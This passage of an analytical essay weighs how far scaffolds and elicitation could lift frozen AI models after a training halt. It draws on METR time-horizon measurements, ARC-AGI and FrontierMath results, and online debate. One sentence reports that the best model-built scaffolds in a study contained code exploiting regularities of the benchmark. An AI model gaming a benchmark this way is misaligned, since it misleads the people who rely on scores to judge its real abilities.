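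METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, found no such difference for programming. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these commercial coding agents with METR's own simpler scaffolds. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat METR's ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, with both running Claude Opus 4.5. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold for that model in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

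METR notes that both products usually work alongside a person, while its tests run the agent without one. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered further help, though no user was present. A scaffold designed for unattended work might have done better.

These results are compatible if scaffolds help most when they supply basic abilities. In the ARC-AGI-3 tests, the large gains came from letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and, probably, write programs. The scaffolds METR compared all let the model act, see the results and use tools. Claude Code and Codex added longer prompts and to-do lists, which made little difference. If this pattern holds more widely, the first good scaffold for a frozen model will provide much of the gain and later ones will add less.

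### Whether newer models overtake structure

In early 2026 a composed system took the lead on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, with a score of 72.9%. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes the system, which generates candidate solutions by reasoning in text, with images and in code. A judge then compares all the candidates' reasoning in a single prompt, because a wrong answer can come with a fluent and confident explanation. Nine days later, a new model, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, took the lead with 84.6%.

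Builders soon put structure around a newer model too. The AI company Imbue (2026) searches for programs much as AlphaEvolve does. It reports 95% on ARC-AGI-2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 2.8 times the original score with the weaker Kimi K2.5. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that the two kinds of progress alternate. Structure improves on the existing models, a new model passes the old system, and builders then add structure to the new model. After a halt, builders could add structure only to the last models released.

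Scores rose more on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Google's AI co-mathematician, a composed system, scored 48%, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* later claimed 98% for the new model. OpenAI credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. The benchmark's makers corrected the problem set between the two results, which may explain part of the difference. The scores show that a new model can far outperform an older composed system, but not how much Google's structure added. Measuring that would require testing the system's underlying model on the same problems without the structure.

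Rodionov's experiments are more informative because he ran each model both ways.

| Model and effort | General agent | Specialised scaffold | Gain in points | Share of missing points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 53.2% | 25.6 | 35% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 71.1% | 20.7 | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 92.2% | 21.4 | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6% | 97.9% | 8.3 | 79% |

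At the extra-high setting, GPT-5.5 with the specialised scaffold did about as well on these games as Sol, the next model, did with the general one, although the GPT-5.5 runs cost nearly four times as much. Sol gained 21 points from the specialised scaffold. The best configuration gained the fewest points, but only because it had so few left to gain, and its gain was a larger share of the points it had been missing.

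Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but his results contradicted this. Among Anthropic's models, the most capable gained the most on the harder tasks. Models may also be unable to absorb some structure through training. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) studied models trained from scratch on nested brackets and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a maze. It argues that a model that can carry out every step of a harness may still be unable to represent the whole computation by itself.

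Scaffolds can remain useful as models improve, which supports the argument about frozen models. But *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini improved more with scaffolds built by stronger models than with scaffolds it built for itself. After a halt, the best frozen model would have no stronger model to build its scaffolds, so it would have to rely on itself or on people. The best scaffolds in the study also contained code that exploited regularities of the benchmark, so their gains may not carry over to other work.

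### Why nobody has found a ceiling

A participant in an online discussion argued that nobody can put an upper limit on what existing models could do. As an example, the participant gave the claim that a strong team could get today's best AIs to automate 95% of current AI research tasks, given four years and a tenth of the compute used to pretrain them. The participant thought most people concerned about AI risk would call this claim false but have no way to disprove it.

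To disprove this claim, researchers would have to study one model for a long time with every method available, which they rarely do. Companies replace their main models within months, so spending years getting the most out of one makes little sense. The tasks also change, from conversation in 2023 to programming agents more recently. By this account, the last language models explored thoroughly were the BERT family, which appeared in 2018. Thousands of researchers spent years adapting them to different tasks.

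The participant compared AI to computer chips. Manufacturers turned to multi-core chips only after an older way of making chips faster stopped working. Similarly, AI developers may be neglecting elicitation because training new models brings larger gains. If a halt removed that option, they would put far more effort into existing models, and past progress on scaffolds would be a poor guide to future progress.

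Another participant answered that trends and some experiments could give a fairly good idea of the limit. In a related discussion, a commenter pointed out that METR had worked hard to improve its scaffolds and gained less than it would have by waiting six months for better-trained models. The commenter took this as some evidence that the best scaffold available three years later would not drastically change the results. The commenter was more open to the possibility of undiscovered gains from training existing models further, because reasoning models had been a surprise of that kind.

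Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3 favour the first participant on one point, since someone who judged the model in July 2026 by its 13.3% in the official harness would have badly underestimated what it could do in a coding agent by October. METR's tests favour the reply, at least for software tasks where models already have good tools. Nobody can disprove the 95% claim, but that isn't evidence for it. The claim also allows a good deal of compute for fine-tuning, so even if it is true, it may not hold for frozen models.

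### The date of the halt

How much structure has to add depends heavily on when training stops. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. A review of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports horizons of two seconds for GPT-2, 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for o3, with the horizon doubling roughly every seven months. METR gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it tested in 2026. METR runs its agents in scaffolds, so these figures already include some of what structure adds.

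Suppose a team wants a system that can finish a month-long software project, about 160 hours of work, half the time. The team would have to make GPT-4's time horizon about 2,700 times as long, but Mythos Preview's only ten times as long. If frontier training stopped a year later, the team would start with a horizon more than three times as long, even at the slower pace of one doubling every seven months.

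The true factors could be quite different. METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model, was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. In a discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique of METR's chart, someone replying on METR's behalf agreed that there were too few long tasks and that Claude Opus 4.6 was already beyond what METR could measure accurately. A system that could finish half of all month-long software projects would also fall well short of AGI under definitions that require a full range of abilities.

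Forecasts differ widely on what existing models could do if frontier training stopped. Patel and Bricken, for example, disagree about white-collar jobs. The participant who made the 95% claim found it plausible that existing AIs could automate almost all of current AI research and much other mental work, given a few years and thousands of independent attempts. That forecast excludes new pretraining but, like Bricken's, allows fine-tuning. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues predicted more narrowly that a model such as GPT-4 might become significantly more capable "in certain areas" with only minor changes to the model itself.
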